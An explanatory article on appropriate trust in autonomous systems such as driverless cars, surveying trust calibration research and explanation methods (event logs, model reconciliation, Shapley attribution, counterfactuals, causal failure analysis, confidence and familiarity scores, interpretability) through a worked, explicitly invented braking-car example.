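# What autonomous systems can explain and what people need to trust them appropriately

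## What does it mean to trust an autonomous system appropriately?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots, insulin pumps that set their own dose, and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as writing software or booking travel). People who use these systems usually cannot check every action, so they have to decide how much to rely on them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have treated that decision as a matter of trust since the 1980s. More recently, a large field called explainable AI has developed around the hope that people will trust a system, or trust it more sensibly, once they can learn why it acts as it does.

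Suppose a driverless car carrying one passenger brakes hard on a street that looks empty, stands still for a few seconds and drives on. The passenger wonders whether there is any danger now, and perhaps whether to book such a car again. A remote supervisor, who watches many of these cars from an operations centre and can halt them or send them instructions, wonders whether this car needs help and whether the next one will brake at the same spot. If a van had run into the back of the car, a crash investigator would want the sensor records, the software's classification of what they detected, and some idea of whether the same inputs would produce the same stop again. The investigator can wait months for an answer, but the supervisor may have less than a minute.

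The US road-safety regulator ended its inquiry into unexpected deceleration in Tesla vehicles because the hazard it had found was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That finding about the fleet doesn't tell a driver why their own car braked unexpectedly, but the driver can at least press a pedal. The roughly 1,000 Cybercabs that Tesla was deploying in Austin, Texas, have no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026), so a passenger makes the main decision when booking the ride and has little left to decide after that.

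In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to influence users' trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) point out that an engineer, an operator and a passenger trust the same vehicle differently. They also distinguish "hard" assurances, which are structured evidence certifiers use to show that a system meets its specification, from "soft" assurances, which are features meant to affect the user's trust. A message on a car's screen saying that the car has stopped for a pedestrian is a soft assurance, and an investigator would not accept it as evidence that a pedestrian was there.

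### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of this research starts from the definition of trust in Lee and See (2004). *Trust in Automation* defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually does what the person relies on it to do under given conditions. Reliance is what the person does, whether they accept the system's action, check it or override it.

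People often use the three words interchangeably, which causes much confusion. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more work than doing the job by hand. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a Cybercab passenger who stops trusting the car halfway through a trip is still relying on it.

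A questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of how people will behave. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, by Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), includes this result in its history of the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a later review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), similarly concludes that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI advice when they should.

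In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) argue that a person always trusts an AI system to do something in particular, which they call a contract, and that the contract should be explicit. For example, someone can trust a self-driving car not to hit pedestrians without trusting it to reach the airport on time. Jacovi and Miller add that trust exists only where the person sees a risk. This counts against experiments that ask volunteers how much they trust a model on a trivial task.

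### Why more trust is not the goal

Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust," because people can trust automation too much as well as too little. In one of their examples, pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control while it flew their Airbus A320 into the ground. In another, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Researchers call overreliance on automation misuse and rejection of it disuse, terms that go back to a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley.

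Appropriate trust can be described with three measures. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. If a self-driving car is excellent on dry roads and poor in snow, a passenger who trusts it about equally in both has low resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average over the year. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A supervisor with high specificity might trust the car's braking but doubt its lane changes, or trust the car in general but doubt it this evening because a camera is dirty.

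Sanneman (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, applies the idea to a vehicle trained mostly on highway data. The vehicle may need no help on highways but do worse on city streets, so its user needs local trust, which varies by setting. Because nobody can try out every setting in advance, Sanneman also wants users to have a global figure, such as miles between failures, as a starting point for unfamiliar roads.

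Lee and See sort the information that could support this kind of trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Sanneman illustrates these categories with a factory robot. The robot places 90% of items correctly (performance) and picks them according to a fixed schedule (process). It can lift up to 10 kg but cannot sense a person in its workspace (purpose), and a worker standing next to it should learn about that sensing limit first.

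People weigh such information unevenly. In the studies that Lee and See review, trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour, and a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error did. This suggests that one baffling hard stop could reduce trust in the car more than braking late at every junction, regardless of which is more dangerous. Appearance also matters. Users have judged websites by their photographs and layout, which have no obvious link to how well the service works.

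### Trust for the right reason

That last finding is a problem for any definition based only on the level of trust. A passenger might trust the car exactly as much as it deserves, but because of its handsome touchscreen. Jacovi and Miller therefore add a condition: trust is *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They give the example of a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together because a well-funded project can pay for both, but the interface does not make the predictions any better.

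Jacovi and Miller turn the condition into a test. Researchers measure how much people trust the system, change its real ability by handicapping it or replacing it with something that is always right, and then measure trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. If engineers quietly degraded the car's ability to detect pedestrians and its passengers felt as safe as before, their trust had never depended on that ability. This may do no harm while the car detects pedestrians well, but the passengers would keep trusting it if a software update made it worse at doing so.

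For rare failures, a passenger probably cannot pass this test unaided. Someone who rides twice a week will not notice the difference between one serious error in a million miles and one in ten million. Jacovi and Miller say that trust may come from watching a system's reasoning and finding it sound, or from evidence about its behaviour, including the verdict of experts who have tested it. The passenger's trust can therefore be warranted if it rests on the experts' verdict, provided that the verdict would have been different if the car had been more or less reliable.

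Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed meaning of appropriate trust, and Jacovi and Miller treat "calibrated" as nearly a synonym for "warranted". Here, appropriate or calibrated trust means trust that rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness, case by case as well as on average. The case-by-case requirement is especially important, as some arithmetic shows.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the average

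People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong recommendations, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and two people each follow 80, matching their reliance to the system's accuracy. One has some ability to tell good advice from bad, and follows 72 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones. The other picks at random and follows 64 right and 16 wrong. If rejecting a wrong recommendation ends well and rejecting a right one ends badly, the first person gets 84 good outcomes and the second gets 68.

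| | Right, followed | Wrong, followed | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective follower | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |
| Random follower | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Good outcomes are the right recommendations followed plus the wrong ones rejected. The selective follower gets 84 (72 + 12) and the random one gets 68 (64 + 4). Both followed 80 recommendations, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from *which* ones they followed. With 80 followed, the total can range from 60, if all 20 rejected recommendations are right, to 100, if all 20 are wrong.

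The last row is the uncomfortable one. The random follower, whose reliance matches the system's accuracy perfectly on average, does 12 points worse than somebody who simply does as the system recommends. If *a* is the system's accuracy and *f* the share of recommendations followed at random, the expected share of good outcomes is

*fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*).

With *a* at 0.8, this comes to 0.2 + 0.6*f*, which rises until *f* reaches 1. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that when a system does better than chance on yes-or-no decisions, a person who cannot tell its right advice from its wrong advice will never do better, on average, than by following all of it. In their example, the system is 70% accurate and the person follows 70% of its recommendations. The final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which ones the person follows.

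Real people seem to resemble someone who follows advice at random more than one would like. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, close to the 25% in which it was wrong, but about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

Jacovi and Miller reach the same conclusion from the other direction. They imagine a model that chooses between two options and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation can still help a user by revealing that the model is right more often on certain kinds of cases. The user can then anticipate when to believe it, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

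The example assumes that all bad outcomes are equally bad. But failing to stop for a child is far worse than stopping for a shadow, and a supervisor could reasonably accept many needless stops to avoid one collision. The example also assumes that each recommendation is either right or wrong and that somebody can find out which. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that trust calibration, still the dominant way of framing AI-assisted decisions, only suits such well-defined problems. They describe a hiker who asks an AI tool for the shorter path, gets a correct answer, and is then hurt in a storm on a trail with no shelter. Whether the hiker trusted the tool appropriately is hardly the interesting question. The objection is strong for open-ended work, such as asking an AI agent to plan a career change. It is weaker for the braking car, because there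 either was something in the road or there was not, and a recording can often show which.

### Explaining more, or limiting harm

The random follower already knows that the system is right 80% of the time. Repeating the figure would not help, and neither would a general account of how the system works, unless it gave some sign of which 20 recommendations were bad. An explanation of the hard stop can fail in the same way. The car's log might show an obstacle score above the threshold for emergency braking. That may be true and useful to the investigator, but it doesn't help the supervisor decide whether this was a false alarm, because the score would have been above the threshold in either case. The available explanations depend on how engineers built the system and what current methods can extract from it, and they may not be the ones a person needs in order to know when to rely on it.

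One response is to explain more, or to build systems that are easier to explain. Lee and See noted in 2004 that easier systems might perform less well, because reliable performance sometimes takes algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. They thought a simpler, less capable system might still be the better choice in some circumstances, because people would use it more appropriately.

The other response is to accept that parts of the system will stay unexplained and to limit the harm those parts can do. A lower speed limit, or a separate device that checks the distance to the vehicle behind, can make a needless stop less dangerous even if nobody knows why it happened. Israelsen and Ahmed take an argument for this approach from earlier work by Miller. People delegate a task so that they don't have to deal with its details, and a system that made them study its inner workings would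 defeat that purpose. They mainly need to know whether the system can do the job within the limits they have set. That might be enough for the passenger, as long as somebody has checked that the limits hold, but the investigator still has to find out why the car stopped.

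## What can autonomous systems explain about themselves?

If the part of a self-driving car that decides when to brake follows written rules, it can list the rules it applied. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, so it has no such rules to list. Analysts have to infer its reasons, mostly by changing its inputs and seeing how its decisions change.

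People also ask different questions about the same stop. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into what the vehicle is doing, why it did something, why it did not do something else, and what it would do if things were different. Answers to "why not" and "what if" questions were rare in the research the paper surveyed.

The following details of the stop are invented to help compare the methods. The car was approaching a pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h. A steel plate over a trench in its lane returned a strong radar echo. A pale plastic bag lay beside the plate, and a puddle next to the bag reflected the sun. The passenger, looking up from a phone, noticed none of this.

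### Event logs and written plans

An event log is a list of time-stamped entries that the software writes as it runs. Engineers decide in advance which events to include, such as sensor readings, detected objects, changes of plan and commands to the brakes. After the stop, someone extracts the entries for those few seconds, which might show, in order, a radar echo 22 metres ahead, a camera detection of class "unknown", an obstacle score of 90 against a braking threshold of 70, and full braking. The entries show what happened and when, but not why the score reached 90.

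Omeiza and colleagues illustrate the value of such records with a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. An unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl who is crossing a road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Investigators would have to work from the vehicle's records of what it detected and which road rules and signs it acted on. They could not recover anything the engineers had chosen not to record.

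A log comes closer to giving reasons if the system makes its decisions in explicit logical steps. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose such a design, which they had yet to build, for a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. One central component receives all sensor information, turns it into beliefs such as "there is an obstacle between A and B", chooses among plans that people wrote beforehand, and stores which belief triggered which plan. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the software looks up the trigger and reports the obstacle, along with the rule against collisions.

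The same design can answer questions about things the rover has not done. Suppose an inspector asks why the rover can't go to a waypoint next to a waste drum. The software does a dry run of the instruction to go there in the rover's decision-making component, finds the condition that blocks it, and reports that the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rover is allowed to go.

A car built this way could report that it stopped because there was an unidentified object in its lane and its rules forbid driving towards one. This makes the rule clear, but the belief that the object was there is harder to explain, because in a modern car a neural network probably produced it from camera and radar data.

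### Telling people only what their picture lacks

A planner may use thousands of lines of facts and rules, most of which the passenger already knows. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues therefore base explanations on the differences between the robot's model of the task and the person's, a method they call model reconciliation.

A model here is a list of the available actions, what each requires, what each changes and costs, the starting situation and the goal. Write *M*ᴿ for the robot's model and *M*ᴴ for the robot's estimate of the person's. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when

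*C*(π, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ) but *C*(π, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ).

A robot's plan may be the best one available in its own model, but a person whose model differs may expect a better one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation in this case as an update to the person's model that makes the robot's plan the best one there too. To find the shortest explanation, the software lists every difference between the two models and tries small sets of corrections to the person's model before large ones. It plans again in the corrected model after each trial and stops when the robot's plan is the best one.

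Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up a block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person's model lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso. Adding the first fact is enough to explain the plan, because it gives the puzzling "tuck" step a purpose.

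An explanation this short can stop working when the person learns more. If the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, the plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer explanation that no later correction can invalidate.

The passenger in the braking car may assume that a car can proceed whenever nothing blocks its lane, but the planner requires the car to have identified everything in the lane. The shortest explanation for the passenger would be "This car stops for anything in its lane that it can't identify." A remote supervisor already knows that rule but doesn't know that there is an unidentified object 22 metres ahead, so the planner would report the object instead. Both explanations would be correct according to the planner's model, but neither would show whether the object was dangerous.

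The method needs both the planner's model and the person's, and the original paper assumes that the robot already has the person's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a later approach that looks for one explanation to suit several possible users. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a language model uses the user's question to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's, so nobody has to write down the user's model.

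### Dividing the credit among inputs

None of this explains how the neural network scored the obstacle. The most common approach to explaining that is feature attribution, which divides a network's output among its inputs. Many versions are based on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on this formula.

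Suppose the obstacle score depends on three inputs: the radar echo (R), the pale shape in the camera image (C) and the crossing on the map (M). The analyst chooses a reference, here an ordinary empty street, and runs the network on every combination of real and reference values. The score is *v*(*S*) when the inputs in the set *S* keep their real values and the rest take reference values.

| Inputs with real values | none | R | C | M | R, C | R, M | C, M | R, C, M |
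|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle score | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 90 |

With *d* inputs in all, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves *i* out. The second bracket is what input *i* adds when the inputs in *S* are already present. The first is the probability that exactly those inputs come before *i* if all of them arrive in random order. With three inputs the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single input and 1/3 for the pair. For the radar echo this gives

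φ(R) = ⅓(30 − 10) + ⅙(80 − 20) + ⅙(40 − 10) + ⅓(90 − 20) = 45.

The same sum gives 30 for the camera shape and 5 for the crossing. All the shares add up to 80, which is the rise from the reference score of 10 to the actual score of 90. Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input that never changes the score gets zero, and when two games are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

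The shares depend on the reference. If the analyst compares the scene with a street where the steel plate is a permanent fixture, the reference score is 30, and the shares become 0 for the radar echo, 50 for the camera shape and 10 for the crossing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this effect in a network that multiplies two inputs. They consider both answers valid because each is based on a different comparison.

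Exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations for d inputs. That is eight for the three inputs here, but over a million for 20 inputs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. For larger networks, analysts estimate the shares from a random sample of combinations. A faster exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids the combinations. The analyst starts from a baseline *x*′, often a black image, and blends in the real image *x* in small steps. At each step the analyst calculates the gradient, which is how much the score *F* would change for a tiny change in each pixel. The share of pixel *i* is its total change times its average gradient along the way:

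IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 runs, but the analyst needs access to the network's gradients. For the braking car, the result would be a heat map of the camera image, perhaps brightest over the bag and the puddle. The method can divide credit differently from Shapley's formula. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while Shapley's formula splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

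A driving network that outputs a path has no single score to divide among its inputs, so Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, measure how far the planned path shifts. They cut the images from six cameras into patches and look for patches that meet two tests: the path stays almost the same if the network receives only those patches, and it shifts a lot if they are missing. The search took between 174 and 1,270 seconds per scene, depending on the network, which is too long for a supervisor who has less than a minute.

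Yang and colleagues also reduce each heat map to three numbers that measure how concentrated it is overall, within each camera, and between cameras. A simple statistical model could partly predict from those numbers which planned paths would end in a collision, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An explanation can attribute a decision to rules as well as pixels. The planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) outputs a number for how strongly each driving rule influenced the path it has just generated. For the hard stop, a rule about keeping clear of obstacles would presumably get the highest number.

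### What would have changed the action?

Even knowing that the radar echo contributed 45 points, the supervisor can't tell what would have had to be different for the car to drive on. A counterfactual explanation provides this information. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough.

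The analyst picks a target outcome, decides which inputs may change, chooses a measure of distance *d*, and searches for the nearest altered input *x*′ that produces the outcome. For the car, that means making *d*(*x*, *x*′) as small as possible while keeping the obstacle score below 70. The answer might be that the car would have driven on if the radar echo had been a third weaker, or that it would have done so if the camera shape had been half as large. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several such answers because the smallest change is not always the most helpful. In this case, the city could replace the plate but could do little about the sun.

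The search requires no access to the network's internals, only the ability to run the network many times. To limit the number of runs, *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) uses the results so far to estimate where the outcome changes from one to the other, and makes further runs where they will be most informative.

Engineers with a simulator can change whole objects instead of numbers. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) deletes one object at a time from a simulated street, repeats the drive and records how much the driving changes. On the invented street, the car drives on if the plate is deleted, but deleting the bag changes nothing because the reflection in the puddle still produces a pale shape.

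One can also keep the scene the same and change what the car did. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) sets this task for video-generating software, which is given a recorded drive and a different path for the car and should produce what the front camera would have filmed in that same world. An investigator could use this to ask whether the car would have hit anything if it had kept going, but it would not explain why the car stopped.

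### Sufficient and necessary causes of a failure

Deleting objects one at a time made the bag look irrelevant, although the bag and the plate together would have stopped the car even without the puddle. To handle such combinations, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) extended a formal theory of causes, previously applied to image classifiers, to machines that act over time. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) then separated two goals an investigator may have.

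To reproduce the failure, the investigator needs a *sufficient* explanation, which is a minimal set of objects that causes the same failure on an otherwise empty road. To prevent it, the investigator needs a *necessary* explanation, which is a minimal set of objects whose removal from the full scene averts the failure. A set is minimal if every object in it is needed, and a failure can have several explanations of each kind.

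Yaacov and colleagues show the difference with a simulated car that crashes on a track full of obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone reproduce the crash, but removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because 1, 5 and 6 also reproduce it. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it. On the invented street, the plate and the bag together are sufficient for the stop, and so are the plate and the reflection. Removing the plate prevents the stop, and so does removing both the bag and the reflection.

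An object's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. The plate has a degree of 1, the bag and the reflection each have ½, and the crossing has 0.

Checking every set of objects soon becomes impractical, so Yaacov and colleagues use these degrees as a guide:

1. Simulate the original failure, then run 50 variations, each with a random group of objects missing.
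2. Keep the smallest groups whose removal changed the outcome, and estimate each object's responsibility from them.
3. Remove objects from the original scene in order of estimated responsibility until the failure disappears.
4. Test smaller subsets of the removed objects, and keep the first that still prevents the failure.

With 15 to 19 obstacles, the method took between 52 and 2,305 simulated drives, depending on the track, while trying every set in order of size took 159 to 3,169. The method needs a simulator but no access to the network's internals. How well the answer applies to real streets depends on how closely the simulator matches them.

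*Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the analyst move objects as well as delete them. The method assigns more responsibility to objects that need only a small move to change the outcome. The investigator might then learn that the car would have driven on if the plate had been half a metre further to the left.

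### Similar past cases

A supervisor may care more about how such stops usually turn out than about their causes. The software can retrieve similar cases by converting each recorded scene into a list of numbers, measuring the distance from the new scene to every stored one, and returning the closest few with their outcomes. For the braking car, it might report that four of the five most similar stops were for litter or road plates and one was for a child's coat. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes this nearest-neighbour approach from comparing a new case with prototypes, a small set of typical examples.

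Retrieved cases can also shape the decision. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (2025) describes software that narrows its archive to cases with the same type of risk, then picks those whose scene descriptions are most similar to the current one. A language model uses these cases to choose what the car should do, and the software then adds newly analysed cases to the archive.

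*D'BEAST* (2026) explains a driving program's decisions by tracing them to experiences it learned from, in particular those that ended badly. Researchers replay the training with those experiences left out or their penalties cancelled, then look for starting points from which the original program reaches its goal but the altered one fails. They pick a late decision where the two programs would act differently and look for a small group of bad experiences that accounts for the difference. The explanation lists each experience in that group, such as "episode 435, straight + throttle, road departure", and gives the program's estimated value of each action with and without them.

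If the braking car had learned in this way, the investigator might trace its caution about plates to three simulated crashes. That would require a complete training record and the means to replay it. Finding similar scenes takes only an archive and a quick search, though which scenes count as similar depends on the distance measure the engineers choose.

### How sure, and how familiar

The car's software can also report how sure the network was. The last layer of a network that classifies objects produces a raw number *z* for each class. The softmax function turns these into shares that add up to one:

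*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

Suppose the bag's raw numbers are 2 for "debris", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "nothing there". The shares are then 67%, 24% and 9%, and the software reports debris with 67% confidence. Engineers often correct such figures by testing the network on scenes with known answers. If the answers it gives with 67% confidence are right only half the time, they can divide all the raw numbers by a constant. Dividing by 2 lowers the confidence in debris to 51%. Another way to estimate confidence is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree.

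These figures compare only the classes on the list. If the training data included no steel plates, the network will still divide 100% among the classes it has when given one. A familiarity score instead measures how closely an input resembles the training data.

*PaTAS* (2025) does this one input at a time. For each input *j*, the software computes the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ over the training data, then the new value's distance from the mean,

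*z*ⱼ = |*x*ⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ,

with a lower limit on σⱼ so that tiny variations don't produce huge scores. If radar echoes in training averaged 20 units with a standard deviation of 5, a plate that returns 40 lies four standard deviations out. On photographs of road signs the comparison yields no information, as *PaTAS* predicts and then confirms, because the same pixel may fall on a sign in one picture and on a tree in the next.

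For images, comparing the network's internal representations makes more sense. *TRUST-LAPSE* (2022) takes a random sample of the training data, scores the new input on its distance from the sample and its difference in direction, and multiplies the two scores, so an input must differ in both to get a high mistrust score. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) rescales such scores to a range of 0 to 100 for users. The threshold for familiar inputs is 90, which 95% of ordinary cases meet.

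The car might report 67% confidence and a familiarity score of 35. The supervisor would learn that the network rated debris as the most likely classification and that the scene was unlike most of its training data, but not what made the scene unusual.

### Reasons in words

Most passengers would probably prefer a sentence to any of these numbers. Developers can train a separate text generator to produce one. Omeiza and colleagues describe a system by Kim and colleagues in which one network turns camera images into acceleration and steering, and a second turns the video into text and a heat map. The second network learned from driving videos that people had annotated with reasons. For the stop, it might produce "The car stops because there is an object in the road."

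A chain of thought is different because the system writes it before acting. Some driving systems and most AI agents now use language models that write out their reasoning this way, one word or part of a word at a time. Each new word depends on the ones before it, and so does the final action, so the text is part of the calculation that leads to it. Before a car brakes, the text might mention an unclear object near a crossing, the chance that it is a child, and the small downside of stopping. Even so, the text may not accurately report what produced the action.

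A system that handles language can also take "what if" questions in words. One question in *CausalDriveBench* (2026) is whether a car could have kept its steering unchanged if a truck parked on the other side of the road had drifted half a lane towards the car. The model has to answer yes or no and give the path it would take over the next 1.5 seconds, so an examiner can compare the answer with the path.

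Anyone who can see a written explanation can use it, and it requires less of the reader than any other type of explanation. But writing it takes time, and a car moving at 40 km/h travels another 5.6 metres if it spends half a second writing before it brakes.

### Looking inside the network

Attribution may show that the bag's pixels affected the output, but not what the network identified the bag as. To find out, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it runs.

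If they know what they are looking for, they can train a probe. They collect activations from many scenes, label each scene by whether it contains, say, a crouching person, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. If they don't know in advance, they can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations *h* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

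*h* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, with most of the *a*ᵢ equal to zero.

Here *b* is a constant, the *d*ᵢ are the patterns and the *a*ᵢ measure how strongly each one is present. Researchers name a pattern by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest. They can then set its *a*ᵢ to zero, run the network again and check whether the action changes.

In the braking car, an investigator might find that a pattern that usually appears with crouching children was strong when the bag came into view, and that removing it lowers the obstacle score from 90 to 35. The investigator would then know that the network had processed a bag much as it processes a child, but not how often it makes that mistake or what role any patterns that nobody has named played.

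This work needs full access to the network, which usually only its developer has. Building the dictionary is a large job, but checking a single stop against it is fast. Several other methods are slow to run after the event, so only investigators and engineers who can wait can use them.

| Explanation type | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | What happened, and in what order? | The recorder | Storage; someone must choose in advance what to record |
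| Planner's record of triggers | Which belief and which rule led to this action? | Explicit plans and stored beliefs | A lookup, or one dry run |
| Model reconciliation | What does this person not know that makes the plan look wrong? | The planner's model and an estimate of the person's | A search with repeated planning |
| Feature attribution | How much did each input contribute, compared with a reference? | Repeated runs; gradients for some methods | 2ᵈ runs for exact Shapley values; 20 to 300 for integrated gradients; minutes for camera-based planners |
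| Counterfactual | What small change would have led to a different action? | Repeated runs, or a simulator | Many runs |
| Sufficient and necessary causes | Which objects reproduce the failure, and which must go to prevent it? | A simulator | 52 to 2,305 simulated drives with 15 to 19 obstacles |
| Similar past cases | What happened in situations like this one? | An archive, or the training record | A quick search; far more if training must be replayed |
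| Confidence score | How strongly did the network favour this answer over the others on its list? | The network's outputs | Almost none; more with several networks |
| Familiarity score | How much does this input resemble the training data? | Training data, often internal representations too | A quick comparison |
| Written rationale or chain of thought | What reasons does the system give in words? | The text | Training a generator, or extra time before acting |
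| Internal features | What patterns inside the network were active, and did they matter? | The full network | A large job once, then little per decision |

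## What do people need to know to rely on a system well?

Engineers have methods to produce the explanation types above, but that doesn't mean anyone needs them. What people need to know depends on what they can decide. The supervisor of the braking car has perhaps a minute to decide whether to send it on, keep it where it is or divert the cars behind it. The passenger can decide little more than whether to stay seated.

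### Understanding for a purpose

In *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) argue that understanding a system matters only as far as it helps people reach their goals. They divide people into three groups by goal, and each group needs a different kind of intelligibility.

*Affectees* are people affected by the system's actions who neither build nor use it, such as the driver of a van behind the car. They can at most change the system's inputs, so they need to know which inputs make a difference, for example whether the car would have braked if the plate had not been there. They don't need to know how the system computes its actions from those inputs, just as someone can know that a program outputs *x*² − *y*² without knowing which of many possible procedures it follows.

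*Users*, such as the passenger and the supervisor, rely on the system to get something done. They need to know what it is for and in which conditions it performs acceptably. A good safety record can't replace this knowledge, because a user who knows only the record can't tell whether it covers conditions like tonight's fog. If the developers tested the system properly, their design documents should contain most of this information.

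*Engineers* want to change the system, so they need to know the internal processes that cause its behaviour. Anyone who wants to understand those processes counts as an Engineer, whatever their job, so the crash investigator often does. Zhou and Danks thought that the methods of the time could almost never provide this understanding for deep neural networks. Researchers can now find and name some of the patterns inside a network, but they are still far from fully explaining its behaviour.

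The argument implies, oddly, that a false statement can make a system more intelligible, and Zhou and Danks accept this. For example, "This car stops for anything in its lane that it can't identify" might be untrue at motorway speed but still help a passenger who only takes short trips in town. A simplification does no harm if it is wrong only about conditions the person never meets. That is hard to guarantee with a driverless car, because nobody chooses when an unusual situation comes up.

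### What it is doing, why, and what comes next

A designer still has to get from a broad goal, such as keeping the cars moving safely, to the contents of the supervisor's screen. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, take their approach from research on situation awareness, which first drew attention in aviation as cockpits became more automated. They set out three levels of information about an AI system:

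1. *Perception* covers what the system did or is doing. The car has stopped short of an object in its lane.
2. *Comprehension* covers why it did so and what this means for its goals. The car can't identify the object, and its rules forbid driving towards one.
3. *Projection* covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, and what would lead to a different outcome. The car may be about to move off by itself, and the next car may stop at the same spot.

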